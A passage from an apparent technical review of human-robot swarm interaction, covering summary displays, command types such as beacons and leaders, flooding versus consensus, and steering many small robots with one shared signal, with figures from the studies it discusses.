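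| Measure, counting only robots still active | Share of tasks within 12 m of the target |
|---|---|
| Nearest robot | 98% |
| Nearest quarter of the robots | 95% |
| Nearest half | 85% |
| Mean position | 67% |
| Nearest three-quarters | 63% |
| Farthest robot | 19% |

At least half of the active robots were close enough to the target in 85% of tasks. Their mean position was close enough in nearly 67%, because a few distant robots often pulled it away from the target. The paper's abstract reports the second figure but describes it as the share of tasks in which more than half of the robots reached the target.

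All six measures leave out robots that the hazards had disabled. When the hazards moved, participants lost a median of 7 robots out of 20, compared with 3.5 when hazards appeared in scattered places. Yet the surviving robots' mean position ended about equally close to the target, at a median of 5.95 metres with moving hazards and 5.80 with scattered ones. An operator who saw only the mean position could not have told that moving hazards were disabling twice as many robots.

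### Simple displays against full displays

Even when bandwidth is plentiful, people may do better with less on the screen. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, tested this with an online game, SwarmControl.net. Players used the arrow keys to push all the robots in the same direction at once. In one experiment, 100 robots had to push a hexagonal block to a goal, and the site randomly gave each player one of four displays:

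- the position of every robot, which takes 200 numbers
- an outline around the outermost robots, which takes at most 200 numbers and usually far fewer
- the mean position, which takes two
- the mean position with an ellipse for the spread, which adds three.

Players were fastest when shown the mean and ellipse, followed by the mean alone, every robot, and the outline. The researchers had expected players to slow down as they were shown less information. Test players said that tracking 100 robots was overwhelming. They found the outline confusing and irritating, because one robot stuck behind an obstacle could stretch it across most of the screen.

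*Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reported three years of results from the same site. By then the mean alone was fastest and the mean with the ellipse was second, while the full view and the outline kept their earlier ranks. Across all the experiments, the paper's abstract gives a total of over 10,000 players, while its text gives over 5,000 people. Its test of the four displays gave a p-value of 2.69 × 10⁻¹⁹, which rules out all four working equally well. The test does not show that the mean alone beats the full view, since one very slow display could produce the same result. The two simplest displays changed places between the papers, so the difference between them is probably small.

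A bigger problem is that the site saved only completed trials, and Shahrokhi and colleagues also removed those that lasted over 300 seconds. If a display makes its slowest players quit, the average time falls even though nobody has played better. Becker and colleagues acknowledged the missing data and noticed that visits to the site did not match the number of saved results.

The task also suited a simple display. Every robot received the same push, so players could steer the middle of the swarm but could not steer one robot separately. The mean position therefore left out mostly information they could not act on. In another experiment on the site, players arranged between one and ten robots in a pattern, and their times rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots. A mean position would have helped little there, because each robot's place mattered.

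The site's other experiments fit this account. Random disturbances up to twice as strong as the player's push raised completion times by only 40%, probably because independent disturbances mostly average out across the swarm. When the swarm ranged from 1 to 500 robots with the same total pushing force, players moved a block through a maze fastest with about 130 robots and slowed only gradually beyond that. The way the push worked mattered far more. When players built a three-block pyramid with 16 robots, the median time was four times as long for those who could only repel the robots as for those who could attract them.

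None of these games included delay or missing reports. They provide evidence about what to put on a screen, which a designer with a fast link could apply by collecting every robot's position and computing the mean at the operator's end. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, ran four user studies and concluded that the way a display presents summary information significantly affects how well people can work with a swarm.

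### Recognising a behaviour from a few robots

Sometimes an operator mainly needs to know what the swarm is doing, and reports from a few robots may be enough to tell. Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, simulated 100 robots that could settle into either a flock, all travelling in the same direction, or a torus, a ring circling an empty middle. They chose settings that made the two outcomes about equally likely, so the settings gave no hint of which would form.

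Each sampled robot reported only how fast it was turning and how many neighbours it had. Neither number requires the robot to know its position or heading, so these reports still work when localisation fails. Robots in a ring keep turning and have few neighbours, while robots in a flock mostly go straight and are tightly packed.

A naive Bayes classifier combined the robots' reports. For each report, it compares how often that number of neighbours occurs in a ring with how often it occurs in a flock, then multiplies the ratios from all the reports. In swarms of 200, for example, robots had an average of 19 neighbours in a ring (standard deviation 4) and 47 in a flock (standard deviation 12). If the counts follow bell curves, a report of 25 neighbours is about 6 times as likely in a ring as in a flock. A report of 22 from a second robot is about 20 times as likely, and the two reports together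 favour a ring by about 115 to 1. The real classifier used frequencies from its training runs instead of bell curves. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reports are independent, which nearby robots' reports may not be.

Brown and Goodrich trained the program on 100 runs each of flocks, clockwise rings and anticlockwise rings. They then tested it on 100 runs from random starting positions, of which 53 became rings and 47 became flocks. After the swarm had 90 seconds to settle, the program was very accurate even when only one robot reported.

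The program performed extremely poorly five seconds into a run, because many rings start out looking like stretched flocks, and robots in a stretched flock at that stage have as few neighbours as robots in a ring. Accuracy also fell in a second model of swarming, in which the ring has no large empty middle. There the program needed repeated reports from more than ten robots, and most of its errors were flocks misclassified as rings.

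The program can only choose from the behaviours it has learned, so it would label a broken swarm as one of them. The tests didn't explore this. In the second model, Brown and Goodrich left out the two runs in which the swarm had fragmented and five others that never settled into a clear pattern. *Classifying Swarm Behavior via Compressive Subspace Learning* (Berger, Seversky and Brown, 2016) presents a later method aimed at swarms that have not settled and at very small samples. The method describes the whole swarm's motion as a mixture of a few basic patterns.

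### Whether people see the swarm as one thing

Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) claimed more broadly, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, that the collective state is the basic thing people perceive in a swarm. On this view, an operator sees a flock or a ring rather than a hundred separate paths, and manages the swarm by keeping it in that state or moving it to another.

The other proposed invariant is a trade-off between span, the number of robots the operator observes or influences, and persistence, how long the operator does so. In the accompanying plots, a reader can tell a flock from a ring either by watching 20% of the robots for 2 time steps or by watching 2% of them for 20. In a swarm of 100, both come to 40 observations. A larger span uses more bandwidth, and longer persistence takes more time. Persistence is a poor substitute for span if the swarm changes while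 the reports are still coming in.

Brown and colleagues argue that if people do perceive swarms this way, then swarms should have stable collective states, and people should be able to identify, change and adjust them. They give evidence for each of these consequences but admit that the consequences do not prove the original claim, since they could all be true for other reasons. The evidence that people can identify a state from partial information is especially weak. It consists of the authors' own judgement of the plots and the results of the classifier.

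One of their simulations shows that a swarm's current state can be a poor guide to its next one. The swarm started as a ring, and a simulated operator turned it into a flock by pulling some of the robots towards a distant point for 200 seconds. When the pull stopped, the flock usually turned back into a ring within the 50 seconds allowed for settling. If the operator changed the robots' headings instead, the flock lasted. So a report that the swarm is a flock should also show whether a command is still in force.

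### Operators with only a local view

Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016) showed how much an overview helps by taking it away in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*. They asked people to help 25 simulated robots gather into one cluster in ten minutes. The robots, each about 7 centimetres wide, gathered automatically, but two walls divided their 4-by-3-metre arena into three areas and kept robots in different areas from seeing each other.

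The operator could connect to one random robot at a time and either request a small camera image, which took a second to arrive, or monitor readings from its other sensors. They could also drive that robot, change the behaviour of its whole connected group, or stop the group to count its members.

| Operators | Share of robots in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 16 untrained people, with a view from above | 90% |
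| 19 untrained people, local view only, over three trials | 45%, 53%, 51% |
| 3 people with an hour's training, local view only | 57–69% |
| 3 of the system's developers, local view only | 76–99% |

Untrained people with the local view did no better than a program that sent random commands (p = 0.985). People who started with the view from above did better using the same controls, so missing information is the most likely reason for the difference. Their advantage disappeared when they lost that view, and they managed only 49% and 59% in their next two trials, so having seen the whole swarm earlier did not help them much.

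Practice seemed to help. Trained people and developers spent more of their time checking sensors and less driving robots. But each group had only three people, and the developers already knew the system. The study also had no option between one robot's view and a view of everything. An ellipse for each cluster would have been the natural option to test, but in this arena it would have needed the map as well, because two nearby clusters can be unable to meet if a wall separates them.

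### What operators need to know

Situation awareness is knowing what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured it in the 31 people who did the tablet tasks. The researchers paused each task twice, hid the screen and asked 14 questions, such as where the robots were or how many might soon be lost. Participants also rated their own awareness after the task.

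People who answered more questions correctly tended to bring the robots' mean position closer to the target. The correlation between correct answers and distance from the target was −0.61, though with 31 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8. The correlation was about −0.6 for questions about what was present and what would happen next, but only −0.32 for questions about what the situation meant. Knowing where the robots and the target were seemed particularly useful.

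People's ratings of their own awareness had no significant correlation with performance, so asking operators which display makes them feel best informed is a poor way to choose one. (It is unclear how the ratings relate to the test answers. The paper gives a correlation of −0.51 but describes people who scored well as also rating themselves highly, which would need a positive number.)

These links are probably weaker than they look. Each participant did every task twice, and the researchers concentrated on the second attempt partly because it had more significant correlations. Practice had mixed effects. Between the attempts, the median distance from the target fell from 7.8 metres to 2.5 with scattered hazards but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 with moving ones. Everyone used the same display, which showed every robot, so the study gives some indication of what a summary should contain but cannot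 show which summary works best.

### Choosing a summary

A designer can start by listing the operator's decisions and the information each one requires. To send a new heading, the operator needs to know the swarm's mean heading and how well the robots agree on it. To regroup the robots, the operator needs the number of groups and the size and position of each. To mark a find, the operator needs its position and the number of robots that sense it. The report can leave out any number that would not change a decision.

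The next step is to see what the link can carry. Thirty robots in a field 100 metres across might share a link that has 100 bits a second left after overhead. If every robot reported individually using one-byte numbers, a full set of reports would take 7.2 seconds, during which the robots could move 3.6 metres, nearly their full communication range. Summarising the swarm as three groups, with eight one-byte numbers per group every four seconds, would use 48 bits a second. One robot could also report its identity, position and heading in each cycle, for another 8 bits a second. All thirty robots would then report every two minutes, which would help the operator catch a misleading average. The remaining 44 bits a second would be free for urgent messages.

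If the link can carry every robot's report quickly enough, the robots should send them all. The operator's computer can then show a summary first and individual robots on request. The data can still include robots that are not on the screen, which helps when something goes wrong.

Before settling on a summary, the designer should list the failures that matter, such as a split swarm, a stray robot, a disabled robot or a shared heading error, and calculate the summary with and without each one. If the numbers barely change, the summary needs another number or the failure needs its own alarm. For example, the mean and spread fail this test when the swarm splits into two groups 40 metres apart, and adding the number of groups fixes this. Detecting a shared heading error requires an outside reference.

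Some events shouldn't wait for the next summary:

| Event | When to interrupt | What the message should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm splits | Several robots stay out of contact for more than a few seconds | Size and position of each group |
| Robots disappear | The count falls faster than ordinary straying explains | Number missing and where they last reported |
| Robots find a target or a hazard | At once, but with one message per group | Position and number of robots that sense it |
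| Headings fail to agree | The spread is still wide after the usual settling time | Group and current spread |
| Reports stop | The next summary is overdue | Nothing, because the operator's own computer raises the alarm |

The thresholds matter because alarms multiply with the number of robots, even when the summary stays the same size. If each robot raises one false alarm an hour, thirty robots interrupt the operator every two minutes, and three hundred every twelve seconds. In the bandwidth experiment, single robots broke away early and often, so an alarm for every stray would soon have become useless. It works better if the group checks an event and sends one message. The main group also has to report missing robots, since a robot that has lost its link cannot report itself missing.

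The last step is to test the display on people who will use it. The designer can pause a simulated mission, hide the screen, and ask where the groups are, how many robots remain and what will happen in the next half minute. Some of the missions should contain a hidden split or a silent robot. The designer should record every attempt, including abandoned ones, and compare results for the summary alone, the full view alone, and both together.

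## Choosing the kind of command to send

When a report shows that the swarm is drifting, stuck or split, the operator has to choose how to change what the robots are doing. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues sort the methods into four kinds. The operator can select a behaviour for the robots to run, set a parameter of the behaviour they are already running, change the real or virtual environment they react to, or control leaders, the robots whose motion influences the others. Operators can combine these, for example by selecting a behaviour for the leaders alone. (They can also speak or type an order for software to translate, but the software still has to send the robots a command of some kind.)

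### Selecting a behaviour

The robots store a set of behaviours, such as stopping, gathering, spreading out or travelling on a common heading, and the operator sends the code for one of them. Three bits are enough to encode seven behaviours. Each robot switches to the chosen behaviour when it receives the message and uses local rules to work out the details.

The operator doesn't need to watch continuously, but has to know what each behaviour will do in the current surroundings. People can learn this to some extent. In one experiment the survey describes, people chose between a gathering algorithm and a spreading one, aiming to cover as much of an obstacle-filled map as possible. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from about 60% to about 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

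Specifying which robots should switch can take far more data than naming the behaviour. In a swarm of 100 robots, specifying any subset takes 100 bits, one per robot. A rectangle on the map takes four numbers, or 32 bits at one byte each, but every robot then has to know its own position. Delay can also change which robots are selected, because the rectangle applies to those inside it when the message arrives, and they may not be the ones the operator saw there.

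A robot that misses a message continues its old behaviour, and a swarm running two behaviours at once can split. Repeating a short message uses little bandwidth, and receiving "stop" twice does no harm. If each robot has an independent 20% chance of missing each message, about 6 robots out of 30 will miss a message sent once, but on average only 0.24 will miss all three copies of a message sent three times. Position error causes problems only for commands that refer to a place, such as "gather at this point", rather than those like "spread out".

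### Setting a parameter

The operator can send a number, such as the distance robots should keep from one another. One byte is often enough. Each robot adjusts its own rule to match, and any change in the swarm's overall shape or motion comes from the robots' interactions, so the result is hard to predict from the number.

The simulated flock described earlier shows how this can go wrong. Its robots sensed neighbours within 4 metres and moved towards those more than 3 metres away. An operator who wanted a looser flock might raise the 3-metre threshold to 4.5 metres. No robot would then sense a neighbour far enough away to approach, so nothing would hold the flock together.

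The survey describes a model by Couzin and colleagues in which rules like those of Reynolds's flock each apply in a different zone around the animal. Changing the zone sizes produces four group patterns, but which one appears also depends on how the group started. An operator therefore has to see the swarm's state before changing a parameter, then wait for the new pattern to settle. A slow link may not carry enough reports for the operator to check the result. The survey found hardly any user studies of operators changing parameters this way, and designers mostly set them before deployment.

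### Changing the environment

An operator can also place a marker that influences any robot near it. Some systems use virtual pheromones, which fade like an insect's scent trail, and others use beacons, which make nearby robots adopt a behaviour. A beacon's position, range and behaviour fit into four bytes. It affects robots whenever they come within range, even minutes later, so the operator can set it up in advance. The operator's workload depends more on the size of the environment than on the number of robots. According to the survey, operators have used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 simulated robots.

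A beacon can be a real transmitter or a virtual one, which is a point on the robots' maps. With a transmitter, neither the operator nor the robots need to know where the robots are. With a virtual beacon, each robot uses its own position estimate to decide whether it is in range. If that estimate is off by about a metre, robots near the edge of the range can decide wrongly. With a range of 5 metres, 36% of the area covered lies within a metre of the edge, compared with 10% for a range of 20 metres, so virtual beacons should have a long range where localisation is poor.

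A beacon persists, so the effects of an operator's mistakes persist too. If a message removing a virtual beacon gets lost, some robots keep obeying the beacon. Giving beacons an expiry time would limit the damage.

### Controlling leaders

The operator steers one or a few leader robots, and the rest respond to the leaders' motion. A joystick that sends a one-byte heading and a one-byte speed ten times a second uses 160 bits a second per leader. That is too much for an acoustic link that carries 100 bits a second, but the operator can send occasional waypoints instead. The survey mentions an ocean test in which operators could reach the robots only when the robots surfaced, and used those moments to correct for currents and sensing errors.

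Continuous steering depends on fresh feedback, so delay harms it most. At the delays and speeds in the latency experiment, the leader is 10 metres past its displayed position by the time a correction reaches it. For Mars, Walker puts the shortest possible delay at 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, which rules out continuous steering.

Robots that follow a leader exactly also copy its heading error, so if the leader's compass is off by 60 degrees, the whole swarm heads 60 degrees off course. If thirty robots with compass errors of that size each receive a broadcast heading and average their directions, the typical error is only about 11 degrees. Leadership is therefore most useful when the leader has better localisation than its followers, or when the operator can see where the leader is actually going.

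Leaders can attract other robots or repel them, and researchers often call the repelling kind predators. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* reports that attracting leaders influenced simulated groups more effectively, but changed the groups' structure. A gentler form of control preserved the structure but needed more than one leader and risked fragmentation. *What Types of Interactions do Bio-Inspired Robot Swarms and Flocks Afford* (Goodrich, Kerman and colleagues, 2012) also reports that guiding a group without changing its structure required more than one human-controlled robot. These robots, called stakeholders, respond to both the operator and their neighbours.

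### Selection against beacons

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, compared two of these methods in what they describe as the first study of its kind. They recruited 32 people, mostly students, at the University of Pittsburgh, and each person used one of the methods to control a simulated swarm. People using selection drew a box around some robots, which stayed selected as they moved, and gave them one of seven behaviours. People using beacons placed circles on the map, and any robot inside a circle ran that circle's behaviour.

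Items of information appeared at random places, one every four seconds on average. Robots near an item collected its value and relayed it to a base station, while items with no robot close enough lost value. Participants trained for 25 minutes, then did seven five-minute missions with 50 to 200 robots. The five maps ranged from an open field to a cluttered building whose layout participants had to discover. The figures below are for missions with 100 robots.

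| Average per mission | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions given | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Times a robot changed behaviour | 428 | 1,027 |

All four differences were significant (p < 0.001). Beacons did worse, probably because each one affected more robots than the job needed, including some that wandered into range, and kept affecting robots until the operator removed it. Operators whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower (correlation −0.45), but the number of robots affected made no difference among selection users.

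The gap between selection and beacons was wider in larger swarms. Regression lines fitted to the scores on two of the maps give 693 for selection and 686 for beacons with 50 robots, but 571 and 466 with 200. The researchers had made each robot weaker in the larger swarms to keep the total capability about equal, and automatic control programs scored about the same at every size, so the drop seems to come from the difficulty of instructing more robots. With 200 robots, the number of instructions a user gave correlated strongly with their score for selection (0.79) but hardly at all for beacons (0.09).

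Kolling and colleagues suspect that using beacons takes more training than selecting robots. But selection also scored higher in six of the seven missions when two people who had helped to build the system tried both controls, so practice may not be enough to make beacons perform as well. The setting favoured selection too, because operators need to know where robots are to select them, and here they saw accurate positions without delay. A beacon can work without that knowledge, so the result might not hold for a swarm with poor localisation.

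### How a leader's motion spreads

A leader's motion can spread in two ways. In flooding, each robot copies the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour that has already copied them. In consensus, the robots average speed and direction with their neighbours as usual and give the leader no special weight.

Suppose five robots stand in a chain, all facing north. Robot 1, the leader, turns 90 degrees to face east and stays on that heading. Each of the others can sense only the robots next to it. Under consensus, robot 2's first new heading is the average of 90, 0 and 0, which is 30 degrees.

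| Round | Flooding: headings of robots 2, 3, 4, 5 | Consensus: headings of robots 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 30°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| 2 | 90°, 90°, 0°, 0° | 40°, 10°, 0°, 0° |
| 3 | 90°, 90°, 90°, 0° | 47°, 17°, 3°, 0° |
| 4 | 90°, 90°, 90°, 90° | 51°, 22°, 7°, 2° |

Flooding turns the whole chain in four rounds, or 8 seconds at one round every two seconds. Consensus needs 51 rounds, or 102 seconds, to bring robot 5 within 10 degrees of the leader. Making the middle robot the leader shortens this to 14 rounds.

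The chain might break before then. Under consensus, if robots 1 and 2 start side by side and travel at 0.5 metres a second, they are more than 4 metres apart after about 8 seconds, which is beyond the sensing range of the simulated flock. Under flooding, robot 2 copies the turn when the gap is only 1.4 metres. An operator who leads by consensus should therefore turn gradually or move slowly, so that the followers average more times per metre travelled.

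Consensus handles a bad reading better than flooding does. Suppose the whole chain is heading east when robot 2 misreads the leader's heading by 30 degrees, once. Under flooding, robot 2 turns 30 degrees off course. If robots copy only once per command, the error passes down the chain and all four followers stay 30 degrees off until the next command. If they copy in every round, each follower in turn spends one round off course. Under consensus, robot 2 averages the bad reading with two good ones and goes only 10 degrees off. Robot 3 is never more than about 3 degrees off, and robot 5 never much more than 1.

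If every reading in every round has an independent error of 10 degrees, robot 5 collects four such errors under flooding. Its typical error is 10 × √4, or 20 degrees, compared with about 11 degrees under consensus. But consensus does not protect the followers from a lasting error in their only link to the leader. Robot 2 is that link, so if it always reads the leader 30 degrees too far round, all four followers slowly settle 30 degrees off course.

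### What the leader studies found

Simulations in *Studying direct and indirect human influence on consensus in swarms* (2012) gave broadly similar results. Consensus was much slower than flooding but tolerated more noise. Its convergence time was also erratic when connectivity was high, so a well-connected swarm did not respond to its leader at a predictable speed.

*Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013) and *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014) seem to report the same experiment, in which people steered a swarm between goal points using each method, with and without sensing error. Flooding was significantly more effective. Sensing error reduced performance by about the same amount under both methods, although flooding had been more sensitive to it in the earlier simulations.

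Consensus kept the swarm better connected and more cohesive than flooding did, and it had some advantages at lower speeds. Flooding may weaken cohesion because neighbouring robots can receive the leader's heading by different routes. If the heading was copied four times on its way to each of two neighbours, with a 10-degree error each time, their headings would typically differ by 28 degrees. Under consensus, averaging keeps pulling neighbours' headings together.

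Extra leaders shorten these routes. *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) tested a swarm that chose its own leaders as it moved, keeping every robot within a set number of links, or hops, of a leader. The operator steered the leaders towards goal regions that appeared during the trial. People reached far fewer goals when the limit rose from one hop to two, but raising it to three made no significant further difference. In a chain of 30 robots, a one-hop limit requires at least 10 leaders and a two-hop limit at least 6, so the better performance comes with more leaders to control. Restricting the information sent back to the operator did not worsen performance.

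*Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) describes a related experiment that added sensing error and a four-hop guarantee. This time the error did affect flooding more than consensus, and it caused people more trouble when leaders were sparse. Kolling and colleagues say in their survey that flooding was still better overall but consensus performed better when sensing error was significant. Flooding is the better default for reaching a goal quickly, and the case for consensus is strongest when readings are poor or losing robots would be a serious problem.

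### When more influence hurts

For comparison, Kolling and colleagues ran the same missions in the foraging study with 100 robots that moved at random and collected whatever they passed, as they would if the operator left them alone. On the open map, these robots collected 64% of the available information, compared with 49% for people using selection and 38% for people using beacons. On the three maps with the most complicated obstacles, neither group differed significantly from random motion. The best automatic methods, which spread the robots out and drew them towards items, beat both groups on every map.

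People can help more when the swarm's automatic behaviour is poorly suited to its surroundings. In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013), people searched for targets with a swarm that could either spread out automatically or go to points the operator chose. In complex environments with many obstacles and small passages, the swarm needed some human influence, but beyond a certain point more influence made performance worse. Operators could switch between the two modes, so part of this pattern may be due to people intervening more when a search was already going badly.

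Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall directly controlled the amount of influence the operator had in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019). Their simulated swarm imitates honeybees choosing a nest, and its goal is to choose the best site. Robots leave a hub to explore, return to advertise the sites they have found, and recruit others to assess them. When enough robots are assessing one site, they start signalling for a decision, and the swarm commits once every robot at the hub has joined in.

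In simulation, a weak beacon attracted only the exploring robots that came near it. A strong beacon also drew robots out of the hub and made them ignore sites outside its circle. An operator who stubbornly promoted one site could use the strong beacon to make the swarm choose it, however poor it was. When traps surrounded the best site, an operator who was unaware of them lost at least 80% of the robots with the strong beacon, but no more than 21% with the weak one.

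The user study had 36 participants and 100 robots. Every beacon was the strong type and expired after about 7 seconds. A third of the participants could have eight beacons at a time and a third could have one. The rest also had one, but software limited how many robots the beacon could call out in any direction until others had returned. Each person did three missions of up to 16 minutes, one with an accurate map, one with a map that left out the best site, and one with a map that showed wrong site qualities. The table gives the number of missions in which the swarm chose the best site.

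| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon with software limit | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

The swarm chose the best site in 60% of runs with people involved and 34% without them in the same environments. One beacon worked best when the map was accurate and eight worked best when it was bad, apparently because people used the extra beacons to explore and check what the map showed.

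The software limit had worked well with simulated operators, raising the success rate of one that always trusted its map from 33% to 52%. Real people were less stubborn, and the limit mostly hindered them.

Too much and too little influence caused different failures. Some operators placed beacons so persistently that the robots never agreed, and in four of the twelve missions with eight beacons and an accurate map, the swarm ran out of time. In other missions, the swarm stayed divided between two similar sites, and the operator had too little influence to make it choose one.

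These differences come from small groups. The amount of influence had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.29), but its effect depended on the quality of the map (p = 0.02). In pairwise comparisons, Ashcraft and colleagues found no significant difference between eight beacons and one beacon with any of the three maps. The study is fairly good evidence that the right amount of influence varies, but weak evidence about how much to give in any particular case.

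### How much authority to give the operator

The argument for strong authority is that an operator may know things the robots cannot sense, such as a change of mission or a reported hazard outside their range. A swarm that can outvote its operator might ignore this information. Strong authority also lets the operator break a deadlock. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that letting people make the final choice of site would have saved a lot of time without changing the choice much.

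An operator who can override every robot can also spread a mistake to all of them, which reduces the swarm's protection against single failures. The danger is greatest when the operator is untrained or receives delayed information about the swarm, or when the automatic behaviour already works well.

More operator influence can help even when some information is poor. In the honeybee study, the map was sometimes wrong but the robots' own reports were reliable, so people with more influence could use it to find the errors. If the reports had also been late or missing, the same influence might have caused more harm, as it did for the simulated operator who ignored the traps.

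A designer can also make the operator's authority adjustable. In *Human-Guided Swarms*, Barclay and Jerath (2024) multiply the operator's input by a number called the gain, then add it to the direction each robot would have taken by itself. If a robot would have gone north and an equally strong input points east, a gain of 1 turns the robot 45 degrees towards the east and a gain of 5 turns it 79 degrees. With a gain of zero, the operator has no influence. In a virtual-reality test of the method, a person guided 16 simulated drones through narrow canyons that the swarm could not get through by itself.

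An adjustable gain lets the operator take more control for a difficult passage and give it back afterwards. On an unreliable link, the robots should reduce the gain themselves when commands stop arriving, or they may keep following an old command. When commands take effect gradually, the operator also has to decide when to send the next one. This timing matters for all four kinds of command.

None of these studies compared all four kinds of command under the same delays and position errors. The matches below are therefore inferences from how each kind works and from the partial comparisons above.

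| Link to the operator | Localisation | Task | Command to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, little delay | Good | Guide a flock quickly along a chosen route | One or more leaders, with flooding |
| Fast, little delay | Noisy readings of neighbours, but a well-localised leader | Move slowly without losing robots | Several leaders, with consensus |
| Fast, little delay | Good | Send different groups to different jobs | Behaviour selection for chosen robots |
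| Slow or delayed | Good | Give the same instruction to robots as they reach a place | Virtual beacon with an expiry time |
| Slow or delayed | Poor | Influence robots near a known place | Physical beacon |
| Slow or delayed | Poor | Spread out, stop or regroup | Behaviour selection for the whole swarm, without map coordinates |
| Slow, but with regular summaries | Good or poor | Adjust spacing or another feature of a working behaviour | A parameter change within a range tested beforehand |

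## Steering every robot with one shared signal

The smallest robots have no room for a radio or a computer, so an operator can't select behaviours for them or steer one as a leader. Instead, the operator uses a magnetic field or a light to move them all in the same direction at once. On a flat surface, the command is just two numbers. The robots don't interpret the command, so intent mismatch hardly arises. But the operator can't tell one robot to do something different from the rest.

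### Why the spread stays fixed in open space

Suppose identical robots on a line all move at the commanded velocity u. If robot i is at position xᵢ, then dxᵢ/dt = u, so the gap between any two robots changes at a rate of u − u = 0. The operator can move the mean position anywhere on the line but cannot change each robot's distance from the mean, or the variance, which is the average of the squared distances.

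This limit also applies to robots with inertia. Shahrokhi and colleagues analysed robots that are all pushed by the same force, where each robot has a position and a velocity to control. They worked out the controllability matrix, whose columns show how an input can change the system, first directly and then through the further changes it causes. For identical robots, one column represents an equal change in every velocity, the next represents an equal change in every position, and the rest are zero. A hundred robots have 100 positions and 100 velocities along each axis, but the operator can control only the mean position and the mean velocity.

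A shared motion command therefore can't pull the swarm together the way a click in its middle could in the bandwidth experiment.

### Walls, noise and friction

Walls make robots respond differently to the same command. Suppose two robots are at 0 and 4 metres on a line, with a wall at 10 metres, and the operator tells both to move 8 metres towards it. The first reaches 8 metres. The second would reach 12, but the wall stops it at 10.

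| Command | Positions | Mean | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m, 4 m | 2 m | 4 m | 4 m² |
| 8 m towards the wall | 8 m, 10 m | 9 m | 2 m | 1 m² |
| 8 m back again | 0 m, 2 m | 1 m | 2 m | 1 m² |

The robots stay closer together after they leave the wall. Repeated pushes can squeeze them further, until they are packed as tightly as their size allows. At that point, 100 robots, each 3 centimetres across, form a disc about 32 centimetres wide. A smooth wall squeezes the swarm only at right angles to the wall, so reducing the spread in both directions takes two walls.

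Noise, by contrast, spreads the swarm out, because random disturbances push each robot differently. In open space, the variance of the robots' positions grows in proportion to time. In an enclosed space, it levels off once the robots are spread evenly. An operator who wants a wider swarm can therefore move it away from the walls and wait, or push it through a field of pegs to spread it faster.

Friction allows finer control. *Algorithms For Shaping a Particle Swarm With a Shared Control Input* (Shahrokhi, Mahadev and Becker, 2016) considers walls so rough that a robot pressed against one cannot slide. Suppose one robot is pressed against the bottom wall and another is in the open, 4 metres to its right. A command to move 3 metres right would widen the horizontal gap to 7 metres, while a command to move 3 metres left would instead narrow it to 1 metre. The paper proves that two rough walls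 at right angles are enough to place two robots anywhere in a rectangular space.

The researchers tested this with kilobots, robots 3 centimetres across that move towards the brightest light. A zigzag border held one kilobot still for 90 seconds while the other moved. Their method for placing more robots is slow because the distance travelled rises with the square of the number of robots. Based on the curve fitted to their simulations, placing 130 robots takes about 3.7 million robot widths of travel.

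Random disturbances also prevent exact placement, but coarser control still works. By dragging 100 kilobots along the walls, the researchers made the swarm slant one way and then the other. They measured the slant by the covariance of the robots' positions and reported values from −4,000 to 3,000 square centimetres. The units are probably wrong, because the covariance on their 1-metre-square table could not exceed 2,500 square centimetres in either direction.

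### Switching between the mean and the spread

The controller that Shahrokhi and colleagues published in 2017, after watching people play their online games, uses only the swarm's mean and variance. It cannot control both at once, because squeezing the swarm against a wall takes the mean away from its target. So it alternates:

1. It measures the mean position, the mean velocity and the variance along each axis. It also needs to know where the walls are.
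2. It steers the mean with a push equal to one constant times the distance to the target, minus another constant times the mean velocity. With constants of 4 and 1, a swarm half a metre from the target and approaching at 1 metre a second gets a push of 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1. The second term acts as a brake.
3. If the variance along an axis rises above an upper limit, it replaces the target on that axis with a wall.
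4. It keeps pushing towards the wall until the variance falls below a lower limit, then restores the original target.

With a single limit, the controller would keep switching back and forth as the variance hovered around it. Suppose the limits are 3 and 1 square metres. The two robots in the wall example start with a variance of 4, so the controller sends them to the wall until the variance falls to 1. If noise then adds 0.1 square metres a second, they have 20 seconds before they must go back. At 0.5 metres a second they can travel 10 metres in that time, so they can't reach a target farther than that from a wall without another squeeze on the way.

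In simulations with 100 particles moving at up to 3 metres a second, the swarm's mean position overshot its target by 1%, with a rise time of about 1.5 seconds. A separate controller held the variance at a chosen value by moving the swarm towards a wall or away from it. Stronger noise made that controller more responsive, because it relied on noise to spread the swarm out.

### Pushing an object through a maze

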